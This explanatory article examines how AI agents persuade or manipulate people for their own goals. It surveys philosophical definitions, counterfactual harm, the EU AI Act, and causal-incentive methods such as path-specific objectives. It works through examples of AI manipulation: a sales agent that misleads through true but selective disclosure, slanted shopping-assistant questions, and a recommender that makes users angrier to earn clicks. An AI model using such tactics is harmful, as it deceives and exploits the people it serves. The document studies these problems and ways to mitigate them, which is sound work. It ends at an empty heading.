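# Persuasion and Manipulation by Artificial Agents That Pursue Their Own Goals

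## What does it mean for an artificial agent to influence someone for its own ends?

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal. Many such systems reach their goals through what people do. A recommender system, which picks the next video or news item for a user, earns its reward when the user clicks, and a sales chatbot earns its reward when the customer buys. Influence is any change that one agent brings about in what another believes, values or does. The agent that tries to bring about the change is the influencing agent, and the person or other artificial agent it tries to change is the target. Writers dispute where persuasion stops and manipulation starts, but the basic problem can be described with the neutral word "influence".

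An agent can have "its own ends" without being selfish or aware. A company usually chooses the agent's goals and profits from them. The goals are the agent's own only in the sense that they guide its choices, whatever the person it is trying to influence would prefer.

### Agents, beliefs and interests

Some programs affect people without being agents. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) cite a rough test from Kenton and colleagues, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A printed leaflet fails this test because it stays the same however readers respond. A chatbot that learns from sales figures would pass, since it would switch to talking about price if that increased sales.

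Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, build such an agent from a few parts. It is in some situation *s* and can take any of several actions. Its beliefs are a model of the world that gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome. Its utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that fit the goal better. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

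EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*),

which is the probability of each outcome *s′* times its utility, summed over all outcomes. If a chatbot gets 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, a pitch that it expects to work on three customers in ten has an expected utility of 0.3. A pitch with better odds beats it, whatever either pitch does to the customers.

Real systems seldom work through this calculation. A chatbot may have learned by trial and error that a certain sentence increases sales. Burr and colleagues point out that a recommender trained on clicks learns what makes a person click without learning why. In such cases, "belief" and "goal" are shorthand for how the system behaves.

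The target's interests are what is good for them by their own values, and this can differ from what they choose. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on which human wishes AI should follow, distinguishes revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's behaviour, from informed preferences, which are what the person would want if rational and informed. When someone clicks a misleading headline and finds nothing useful, the click reveals a preference even though the person gained nothing from it.

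Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and to use them to predict or change behaviour. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes how this ability could both help and harm users of language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. A model that infers what a user wants can understand a vague request for help with a tax return. The same inference could help it make the user want a product that is not in their interests. Theory of mind makes influence more precise, but the chatbot that learned its sentence by trial and error shows that an agent can influence people without it.

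### Counting, ignoring and opposing the target's interests

An agent can count the target's interests, ignore them, or work against them. A single number captures the difference. Write the agent's utility as

U = G + *w*V,

where G is what the agent gets by its own goal, V is how well the target does by the target's values, and *w* is the weight that the agent gives to V. A positive *w* means that the agent counts the target's interests, zero means that it ignores them, and a negative *w* means that it will pay something to make the target worse off.

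An agent may know a great deal about someone's interests and still give them no weight. Burr and colleagues describe systems that offer users what they like in return for clicks or purchases. Such a system uses a model of the user's utility for prediction, but the model doesn't change the system's own utility function. In the notation above, *w* is zero, though the agent's estimate of V may be excellent. The user benefits as long as the two goals align, but nothing in the agent keeps them aligned.

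Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain conditions an agent's indifference must by itself do damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and the agent's utility function includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature means less of another. As long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the agent can score higher by giving up a little of it and spending the freed resources on a feature that it does count. Every omitted feature therefore ends at its minimum. If that minimum is low enough, and if gains elsewhere cannot make up for unlimited losses in that feature, the person ends up arbitrarily badly off.

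The proof assumes that the agent keeps optimising indefinitely, but not that it is hostile. Indefinite optimisation is a lot to assume of a chatbot that talks to one customer for five minutes, so harm in a single conversation needs a simpler explanation.

### A sales agent that tells only the truth

Take a constructed example. A customer must choose one of three plans. A sales agent earns 1 if the customer takes plan A and 0 otherwise. The customer is mistaken about all three:

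| Plan | What the customer believes it is worth | What it is really worth to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 2 |

If the agent says nothing, the customer takes plan C, expects 5 and gets 2. If the agent accurately describes only plan A, the customer believes the description, raises the estimate of A from 3 to 6, and takes A. If the agent had described all three plans, the customer would have taken B and got 9.

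Whether the agent did the customer a favour depends on what the sale is compared with. The customer gets 6, which is more than the 2 they would have got with no influence but less than the 9 they would have got with full information.

The agent has other honest routes to its reward. It could keep quiet about A and reveal that C is worth only 2, and the customer, now comparing 3, 2 and 2, would take A. The customer will choose A if the agent reveals at least one true value but withholds B's, and will choose B if the agent reveals B's value, whatever else it reveals.

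Now suppose plan A has a hidden defect that lowers its value to the customer from 6 to 1. The agent gives the same description as before, a list of features that are together worth 6. The description is still true, and the customer takes A again.

| | No influence | The agent describes A | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | takes C, gets 2 | takes A, gets 6 | takes B, gets 9 |
| Hidden defect | takes C, gets 2 | takes A, gets 1 | takes B, gets 9 |

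With the defect, the customer loses on both comparisons. The agent's score is 1 whether the sale helps or harms the customer.

We cannot infer the agent's attitude from the sale either. Suppose the agent knows what the plans are worth. Without the defect, selling A gives it 1 + 6*w*, while B gives it 9*w* and C gives it 2*w*. It will sell A for any *w* between −1/4 and 1/3, so it could be mildly malicious, indifferent or slightly concerned for the customer. It mentions B only if *w* is above 1/3. With the defect, that threshold falls to 1/8, because the customer loses more by buying A. But an agent that cares about the customer may still sell A if it does not know of the defect. At *w* = 0.2, an agent that knows of the defect steers the customer to B, while one that does not know sells A.

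In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) simulated a similar case, in which a shopping assistant asks one question about the shopper's preferences. A separate recommender, which has no information about sponsorship, then picks between two products. When Li instructed the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's, the share of sponsored picks rose from 40% to 70%, even though the simulated shoppers answered honestly. Compared with a neutral question, the slanted one left shoppers worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none. Merely telling the assistant that the platform profited from one product changed no choices. The test therefore shows that slanted questions can change which product is picked, but it gives no reason to think that assistants ask them unprompted.

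AI agents can also be the target of influence. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, steers the agents using only the order, salience and timing of true information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of indifference to truth in language models, lists paltering (misleading people with true statements) as one of four forms of the behaviour.

### Harm compared with what?

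The double verdict on the sales agent is not a quirk of the numbers. On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. One first picks a default action, and the harm is then the expected value of

max{0, V(default) − V(actual)}.

If the default is silence, the sales agent's harm is 0 without the defect and 1 with it. If the default is full disclosure, the harm is 3 without the defect and 8 with it. Richens and colleagues vary the default by case, suggesting a placebo for a medicine and the standard clinical policy for a negligent medical decision. By analogy, silence seems the fair default for a stranger's sales pitch, and full disclosure for an adviser the customer has hired to find the best plan.

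The formula counts losses person by person, which matters once an agent talks to many people. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some who would have recovered without it, one in ten of all patients. A sales pitch can likewise raise customers' average welfare while leaving some of them worse off.

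Other baselines also have problems. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) measures harm against a default level of well-being, which someone still has to choose. Carroll and colleagues reject comparing people with how they were before they encountered the system, because people change without anybody's influence and many changes are good for them, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Some researchers therefore estimate how a person would have changed without a recommender. This is the right way to compare against no influence, but it relies on estimating something that nobody observed.

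Full information is just as hard to observe, and experiments only approximate it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested adding a short request for a comparison to the user's question. Across ten open models, this addition cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. That figure doesn't show how much better off the users would be.

A study with real people shows that an agent can greatly change what people choose without causing a similarly large measured loss. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a chatbot instructed to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% with a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, the share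 who kept the book did not differ significantly between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer of the persuaded participants kept theirs. Participants still lacked full information, because they learned about the steering but not about the books they might have liked better.

### The modelling problem

A formal account of influence has to represent the agent's goal, the target's beliefs and values, how messages change them, and what the target knows about the agent. The goal was easy to represent in the sales example because it was a single number.

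The target's beliefs and values were easy to handle in the example only because it merged them into one figure per plan. Li gives a case that separates them. Two shoppers want headphones, and both truthfully say that comfort matters more to them than battery life. The recommender picks the more comfortable pair for both. For one shopper this is the better choice, worth 0.801 compared with 0.530 for the other pair. The second shopper cares most about a feature the question left out, and gets 0.525 when the other pair would have given 0.760. The products, question, answer and recommendation are identical in both cases, so an outside observer who knows all four cannot tell whether the recommender served the shopper or failed them.

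Messages can change values as well as beliefs. Burr and colleagues warn that long exposure to a recommender may alter a user's utility function, with behavioural addiction as the extreme case. Both comparisons then become ambiguous because the person would score the same outcome differently before and after the change, so a modeller has to choose which scoring to use.

What the target knows about the agent can change the result. The customer in the example took a selective description at face value. A customer who knew that the agent earned money only from plan A could have wondered why it never mentioned B. In the standard economic model, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) restates it, listeners who reason correctly cannot do worse on average with a message than without one, because they can always ignore it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and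 Roberts, 1986) shows that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows an interested party's preferences may get all the relevant information from that party alone. People often reason less well than these models assume. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a sender disclosed nothing.

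People who suspect that they are being influenced may also respond to it. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes a shopping site that earns more from expensive items and a user who has noticed this. The user rewords the search to counter the bias, the site may expect the rewording and correct for it, and the user may expect that correction in turn. Anyone modeling influence has to decide how many of these steps each side can anticipate.

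## What separates persuasion from manipulation?

The sales agent told the customer nothing false, and the customer thought about the offer before buying. Some writers would call that persuasion, others manipulation, and on some definitions it is both. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people define the two terms so that they can overlap.

### Three ways of relating them

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. It defines persuasion as any shaping of beliefs or actions that people can at least in theory resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make people's decision-making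 worse. Deception is the kind of manipulation that gives someone a false belief. Many real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. For example, a fitness coach may cite good studies about exercise and also make the client ashamed of their body.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on this scheme and separates two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to deliberate, and by the paper's definition all manipulation causes it, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs only if the target changes a belief or an action and is worse off as a result. Suppose a chatbot invents a statistic to scare a man into seeing a doctor, and the doctor catches a tumour early. The chatbot has caused process harm but no outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give an example of outcome harm without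 process harm, in which good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, and nobody knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

If harm means ending up worse off than one otherwise would have, the man with the tumour suffered none, so process harm seems closer to a wrong than to a harm. El-Sayed and colleagues note that writers commonly regard manipulation as a pro tanto wrong, meaning one that counts against an act even when other considerations outweigh it.

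Other writers treat persuasion and manipulation as opposites, reserving "persuasion" for influence that works through reasons and "manipulation" for influence that bypasses them. Carroll and colleagues also treat the two as opposites, but distinguish them by awareness and consent. They count influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and as coercion if the person knows about it but does not agree. Influence is manipulation only if the person is to some degree unaware of it.

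Some everyday cases are hard to classify. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of dressing up for a job interview. A suit gives the employer almost no evidence about what the candidate is like on an ordinary day, so it hardly works through reasons, but it would be strange to call it manipulation. Guilt trips are a difficult case for the version based on awareness. A mother whose son makes her feel guilty for not visiting may know exactly what he is doing and resent it, but he is hardly coercing her, since she can still stay at home.

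In a wider sense, "manipulation" covers much more than talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him, takes him to the ward and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules force her to comply. In the wide sense, the man has manipulated both of them, because he changed what the officer believed and what the psychiatrist was able to do.

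On this usage, people can manipulate others by altering their options, by changing what they stand to gain or lose, by staging events for them to see, or by talking to them. Persuasion is one route among these, and it adds three things:

- The influencing agent communicates something to the target.
- The target takes the message into its own reasoning.
- The target regards the resulting decision as its own.

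Any one of these can be missing while the other two are present. When Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, Othello reasons about what he sees and considers the conclusion his own, but nobody has told him anything. A subliminal advertisement, if it worked the way people imagine, would communicate a message that bypassed the viewer's reasoning, though the viewer might think the resulting urge was a free choice. The psychiatrist receives a request and reasons about it soundly, but she would not call the admission her decision.

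The sales pitch has all three features, so it is persuasion in this sense. It could still be manipulative in the narrower sense people use as a criticism.

### What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers have mostly tried to define that narrower sense of manipulation as trickery, pressure or bypassing reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests each idea against cases.

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason altogether fits the imagined subliminal advertisement. It does not fit the guilt-tripped mother, who deliberates as much as ever, with guilt as one more thing to weigh. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a less strict definition, which is hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This includes a surgeon who steers a patient towards an operation by quoting a 90% survival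 rate when a 10% death rate would have put the patient off. But it wrongly excludes a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the teenager hides neither the method nor the aim.

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. Iago does all of this to Othello. Peer pressure is harder to explain this way, because friends who really will mock someone for not smoking have not misled them. Defenders of the account disagree about whether the manipulator's knowledge or the facts determine what is faulty. Claudia Mills requires that the manipulator know the reasons on offer to be bad, while Jason Hanna's test is whether they are in fact bad. The disagreement matters for machines because a system that does not know what is true could not trick anyone in Mills's sense.

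Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) says the most influential is hidden influence. Both papers criticise the account they name, which suggests that the subject is unsettled.

Treating manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion accounts for the nagging teenager. It also fits a physician who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms. But it does not cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without penalizing him for doubting what he says. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

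Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of these cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle (2025) answers that both lead people into mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces weakness of will, in which people act against their better judgement. This fits a father who knows he shouldn't buy the phone and gives in anyway. It fits less well if he calmly decides that a quiet house is worth buying a phone, because then the nagging has worked without him making a mistake.

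Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The man with the tumour fits Renzo's account well. He was right to see a doctor, but he went because of an invented number. It is hard to say, though, which reasons count. The customer in the sales example has the best reason to buy plan B if we go by the facts, but plan C if we go by what they believed at the start.

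According to Klenk (2022), an influencer manipulates when it does not care whether its method reveals reasons to the target. This account is attractive for machines because indifference is easier to attribute to a sales system than a wish to mislead. But suppose the system gives customers a full and honest comparison of every plan only because doing so brings in the most money. On Klenk's account, it is manipulating them even though it tells them everything they need to know, which is hard to accept.

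Shlomo Cohen (2025) denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. He treats it as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the influencer operates a person like a mechanism. Signs of this include exploitation of psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency, and effects the target does not want. Cohen's view works well for borderline cases, such as a cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level. It also classes as manipulation many small tactics people use to smooth over awkward moments, and Cohen concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. A regulator would therefore need another basis for deciding where to draw the line.

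### Four axes for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues, who approach the problem from machine learning, describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask whether a definition should require each of them.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Several definitions of human manipulation already require that the manipulator benefits, and designers can change a system's incentives. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to produce a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn. Still, a system with an incentive to influence people may never learn to do so. And a system with random parameters could, with a tiny probability, behave as manipulatively as any other, even though training never rewarded it for anything.

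Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They state that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. The argument for requiring intent is that it excludes accidents. Many systems try random actions while they learn, and one of those actions might be covert, harmful and rewarding without being part of any pattern. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it would be enough, so a definition that requires it is difficult to apply.

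Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways a system is trying to change them. Without that awareness, they cannot consent and may fail to resist unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but they cannot say what has to be hidden. A user may not know how a recommender makes its choices, how the company trained it, or even that it is running. Asking users does not settle the matter, because people tend to say yes when a researcher asks whether a system changed their behaviour. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness only as a useful proxy, because people can recognise a guilt trip while it is working on them.

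One reason to define manipulation as harmful is that nearly every AI system influences someone, often usefully. Without a harm condition, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would count as manipulating their beliefs. But some manipulation seems to do good. Making "yes" the default answer on an organ donor form greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't bother to change it, and one can object to the method while welcoming the result. Requiring harm also means deciding which changes in people are bad. If a news feed makes a reader more left-wing, researchers cannot classify the change as harmful or harmless without taking a political position.

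Of these arguments, the one about accidents is the most persuasive for classifying systems. It is also the least useful for protecting users, because a user who loses money to a tactic is harmed even if the tactic was accidental.

### A definition that needs no intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, wrote a definition for systems that act only by producing text, and they left intent out on purpose. A message is manipulative if a person registers it and then responds in a way that benefits the agent, for at least one of these reasons:

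- The message bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person was under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing as it said.

The list joins the philosophers' three accounts with an "or", so a message has to fit only one of them. The condition about benefit partly replaces a condition about intent. Designers usually know what a system's training rewards, so they can check whether the person's response raised the system's score. If it did not, Kenton and colleagues would call a misleading message an error.

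Kenton and colleagues raise the objection that the definition covers too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs may bypass deliberation, and novels and jokes play on emotions or set up false beliefs for the sake of a twist. They reply that, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all such behaviour, including the harmless kind. They add that some of the entertainment might fall outside the definition if the agent makes clear that it is entertaining.

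That answer works badly for a ban, though it works for a monitoring tool, where a false alarm only means someone has to look again. The benefit condition narrows the problem, since a health warning counts only if the agent gains when people heed it. But a chatbot rewarded for users' approval gains from every story they enjoy, so those stories would still meet the condition.

### Where the accounts disagree about the sales agent

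Suppose the sales agent describes only plan A, simply because that pitch sells. The table shows the verdicts when the plan has no defect, when it has the hidden defect and the agent knows, and when it has the hidden defect and the agent doesn't know.

| Account | No defect | Defect, agent knows | Defect, agent does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason altogether | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Depends on what must be hidden | Depends on what must be hidden | Depends on what must be hidden |
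| Trickery, by what the agent knows | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |
| Trickery, by the facts | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure | No | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts are doubtful because the pitch directs the customer's attention without adding false beliefs. It gives the customer no false belief about plan A, which works, and the customer already held the false beliefs about B and C. The only mental state that might be faulty is the customer's attention, which the agent drew to A when B deserved it more. Whether the influence is hidden is hard to judge because the customer knows that a sales agent is trying to sell something, but does not know what it left out.

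Noggle explains manipulation in terms of mistakes, which raises the question of what baseline to use. Suppose a sales pitch leads a customer to choose A when B would have been better, but without the pitch the customer would have chosen C, which is worse than A. Whether the pitch led the customer into a mistake depends on whether A is compared with B or with C.

A transcript of the sale would be enough to judge the row on pressure, but little else. The other rows depend on what the customer believed and noticed, or on what the agent knew and how it chose its pitch.

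### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it; the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour; and they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. *Article 5* adds that the distortion works by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.

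The ban therefore applies only when both the process and the outcome are bad. Akbulut and colleagues treat process harm alone as sufficient, so they would call many things manipulation that the Act permits. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also recognise "lawful persuasion". According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), such persuasion is transparent and respects individual autonomy.

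Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation requires intent. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring that the provider or deployer intends significant harm, and infers that manipulation for the user's benefit may be legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* holds that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. The Act's wording favours the second reading, because a system need only have the "effect" of distorting behaviour and be likely to cause harm. But the word "purposefully" leaves some room to argue about whether the ban covers systems that learn a manipulative technique by themselves.

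Franklin and colleagues criticised the June 2023 draft of the Act for not defining its central terms. They proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the test partly circular, because the Act uses informed decisions to identify the manipulation it bans. They also pointed out that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences, so a system could change what people want now and affect what they do much later. The final text still refers to behaviour.

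The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action over the Act's prohibited practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that, since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

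A sales agent that talks someone into a mediocre plan would probably not cause significant harm in the Act's sense. Consumer law fits better because the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices covers misleading omissions as well as misleading actions. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing that directive with the *Digital Fairness Act*, partly because the old rules predate personalisation and the market for people's attention.

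## How does an agent come to put its goal above another's interests?

The sales agent gave the customer's interests no weight because nobody had included them in its goal. An agent can come to ignore someone's interests in three ways. A designer or user may give it a goal that leaves them out. Training may reward an outcome that depends on how people react, so the agent learns to produce that reaction. Or an agent working on a task unrelated to persuasion may influence someone because that looks like a way to get the task done.

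The simplest way is for someone to give the agent that goal. In Li's simulation, one instruction to a shopping assistant was enough to slant its questions, and the chatbot that sold sponsored e-books for Salvi and colleagues did so because the researchers had told it to persuade. A developer can also train a model directly to persuade. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that this takes no special theory, because rewarding a system for the desired change in people is enough. Companies already optimise systems for engagement and purchases, and other developers optimise them for better exam results or emotional well-being. Such goals may or may not serve the person being influenced, but somebody chose them and can be held responsible for them.

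When an agent's influence on people arises from its training or from an unrelated task, nobody asked for it. A designer who wants to foresee it has to work out from the system's design whether influencing people would help the agent achieve its goal.

### Drawing an incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram is a set of nodes with arrows between them. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. There are three kinds of node:

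- A decision node stands for something the agent chooses.
- A chance node stands for something the agent does not choose, though its choice may affect it. (Everitt and colleagues say "structure node".)
- A utility node stands for the agent's score. No arrows lead out of it.

An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

To draw the diagram for a recommender, start with the decision, which is the choice of posts to show, and the utility, which is the number of clicks. Then add whatever connects them. Everitt and colleagues use three chance nodes: the user's original opinions, the recommender's model of those opinions, and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. The original opinions shape the model, and the model informs the choice of posts. The posts affect the clicks directly, because some posts are more tempting than others. They also affect the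 user's later opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks too. Posts therefore lead to clicks by two paths:

posts → clicks

posts → later opinions → clicks

So far the diagram contains no numbers. To complete it, we give every chance node and utility node a rule that calculates its value from the values of the nodes pointing at it, plus some randomness. The decision node gets no rule because the agent's policy determines its value. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

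An instrumental control incentive is a reason to change something because the change raises the agent's own reward. The formal test is a thought experiment. Let the agent follow an optimal policy, and call its utility U. Now pick a chance node X and some other decision *d*. Keep the agent's actual decision, but give X the value it would have had under *d*, and let the consequences run on to the utility. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

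E[U with X as under *d*] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take account of what the agent has observed.

### A recommender that earns clicks

Some invented numbers make the test concrete. Suppose a recommender can fill a user's feed with varied posts or with angry ones. Varied posts leave her tastes as they would have been anyway, while angry posts give her a taste for quarrels. The recommender's score is the number of clicks per hundred posts:

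| | Original tastes | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Varied posts | 30 | 20 |
| Angry posts | 10 | 50 |

With her original tastes, the user finds angry posts off-putting and clicks on only 10 of them. But seeing angry posts changes her tastes, and the recommender then gets 50 clicks from her. It would get only 30 if it left her tastes alone, so the optimal policy is to show angry posts.

The test keeps the angry posts but gives the user the tastes that varied posts would have left her with. Clicks then fall from 50 to 10, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her tastes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such an incentive could arise in practice, for example, because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict.

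### What a path in the diagram proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram admits the incentive if at least one way of filling in its numbers produces it.

An agent has no instrumental control incentive on X if no path runs from its decision through X to its score. Either the decision does not affect X, so the agent cannot change it, or X does not affect the score, so changing it gains nothing. A designer can therefore rule out the incentive without measuring anything. For example, a recommender would get more clicks if it could set the user's original opinions, but the posts it chooses cannot affect opinions the user held before seeing them, so it has no such incentive on those opinions.

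If there is a path, the result depends on the numbers. Keep the clicks for original tastes at 30 and 10, and vary the clicks that come from a user whose tastes have changed:

| Varied posts, changed tastes | Angry posts, changed tastes | Optimal feed | Incentive on tastes? | Do her tastes change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | Angry | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 25 | Varied | Yes | No |
| 30 | 25 | Varied | No | No |

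The diagram is the same in all three rows. In the middle row, the recommender does best by showing varied posts and leaving the user's tastes alone. It still has an instrumental control incentive because her tastes affect its score. If they changed, she would click on only 20 varied posts instead of 30. That reason for the incentive is absent in the last row.

An agent can also have an incentive to influence someone without manipulating them. A maths tutor rewarded for exam marks, for example, has an instrumental control incentive on what the student knows, because improving the student's knowledge is a way to raise the marks.

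A system can also change people without having an incentive to do so. All of its best policies may shift someone's opinions as a side effect, even if those opinions don't affect its score. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exclude side effects from their definition. They also acknowledge that a diagram cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, and that drawing one requires knowing the causal relations. Designers often know these relations because many follow from how they built the system.

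Carroll and colleagues instead say that a system has an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes the person's values develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Only the top row of the table meets this test. The test is closer to what people worry about, and it covers side effects, but it can't be applied using the arrows alone. Applying it also requires the numbers and agreement on what doing nothing would be.

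### Taking away the reward for changing people

A designer can remove the incentive by cutting the path it depends on. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, rather than for real ones. If the model predicts what the user would have clicked on before the recommender influenced her, the recommender is not rewarded for changing her, but is still rewarded for showing her posts she likes. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier posts, for instance by estimating how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

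Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately interfering with it. A person's political beliefs are an example. To penalise a system for producing bad beliefs, someone would have to list the bad beliefs, which may be unethical for a company to do. A path-specific objective avoids the list by scoring each action on the reward it would bring if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

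In the invented example, the delicate part is the user's tastes, and showing varied posts can be the default. The objective scores both feeds by the column for original tastes, where varied posts get 30 and angry posts get 10. The recommender therefore shows varied posts, and its owner gets 30 clicks instead of 50. A platform that adopts the method will earn less whenever changing its users would have been profitable.

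Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it goes the long way and gets 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because its objective gives it no reason to help them out. In the notation U = G + *w*V, the method changes G and leaves *w* at zero.

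Besides losing reward, the method requires an estimate of how the user's tastes would have developed under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a policy that the designer trusts, forecasting how tastes drift by themselves, or freezing them at their starting point. Over more than one time step, no experiment can measure the quantity that the objective requires, because the permitted and forbidden effects run through the same events. A user who likes the site more will visit more often, which raises clicks directly and also exposes her to more posts that change her tastes. Separating the two effects would require observing her visiting more and not visiting more at the same time. Designers must therefore rely on simulators or extra assumptions.

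The more serious limitation is that removing the incentive protects people only if the system's side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested their method, path-specific objectives, in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones cause more because they repeatedly show users the same topic they already like. Proving that real users are stable in this sense is harder still, and Farquhar and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

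### Whose values should the agent serve?

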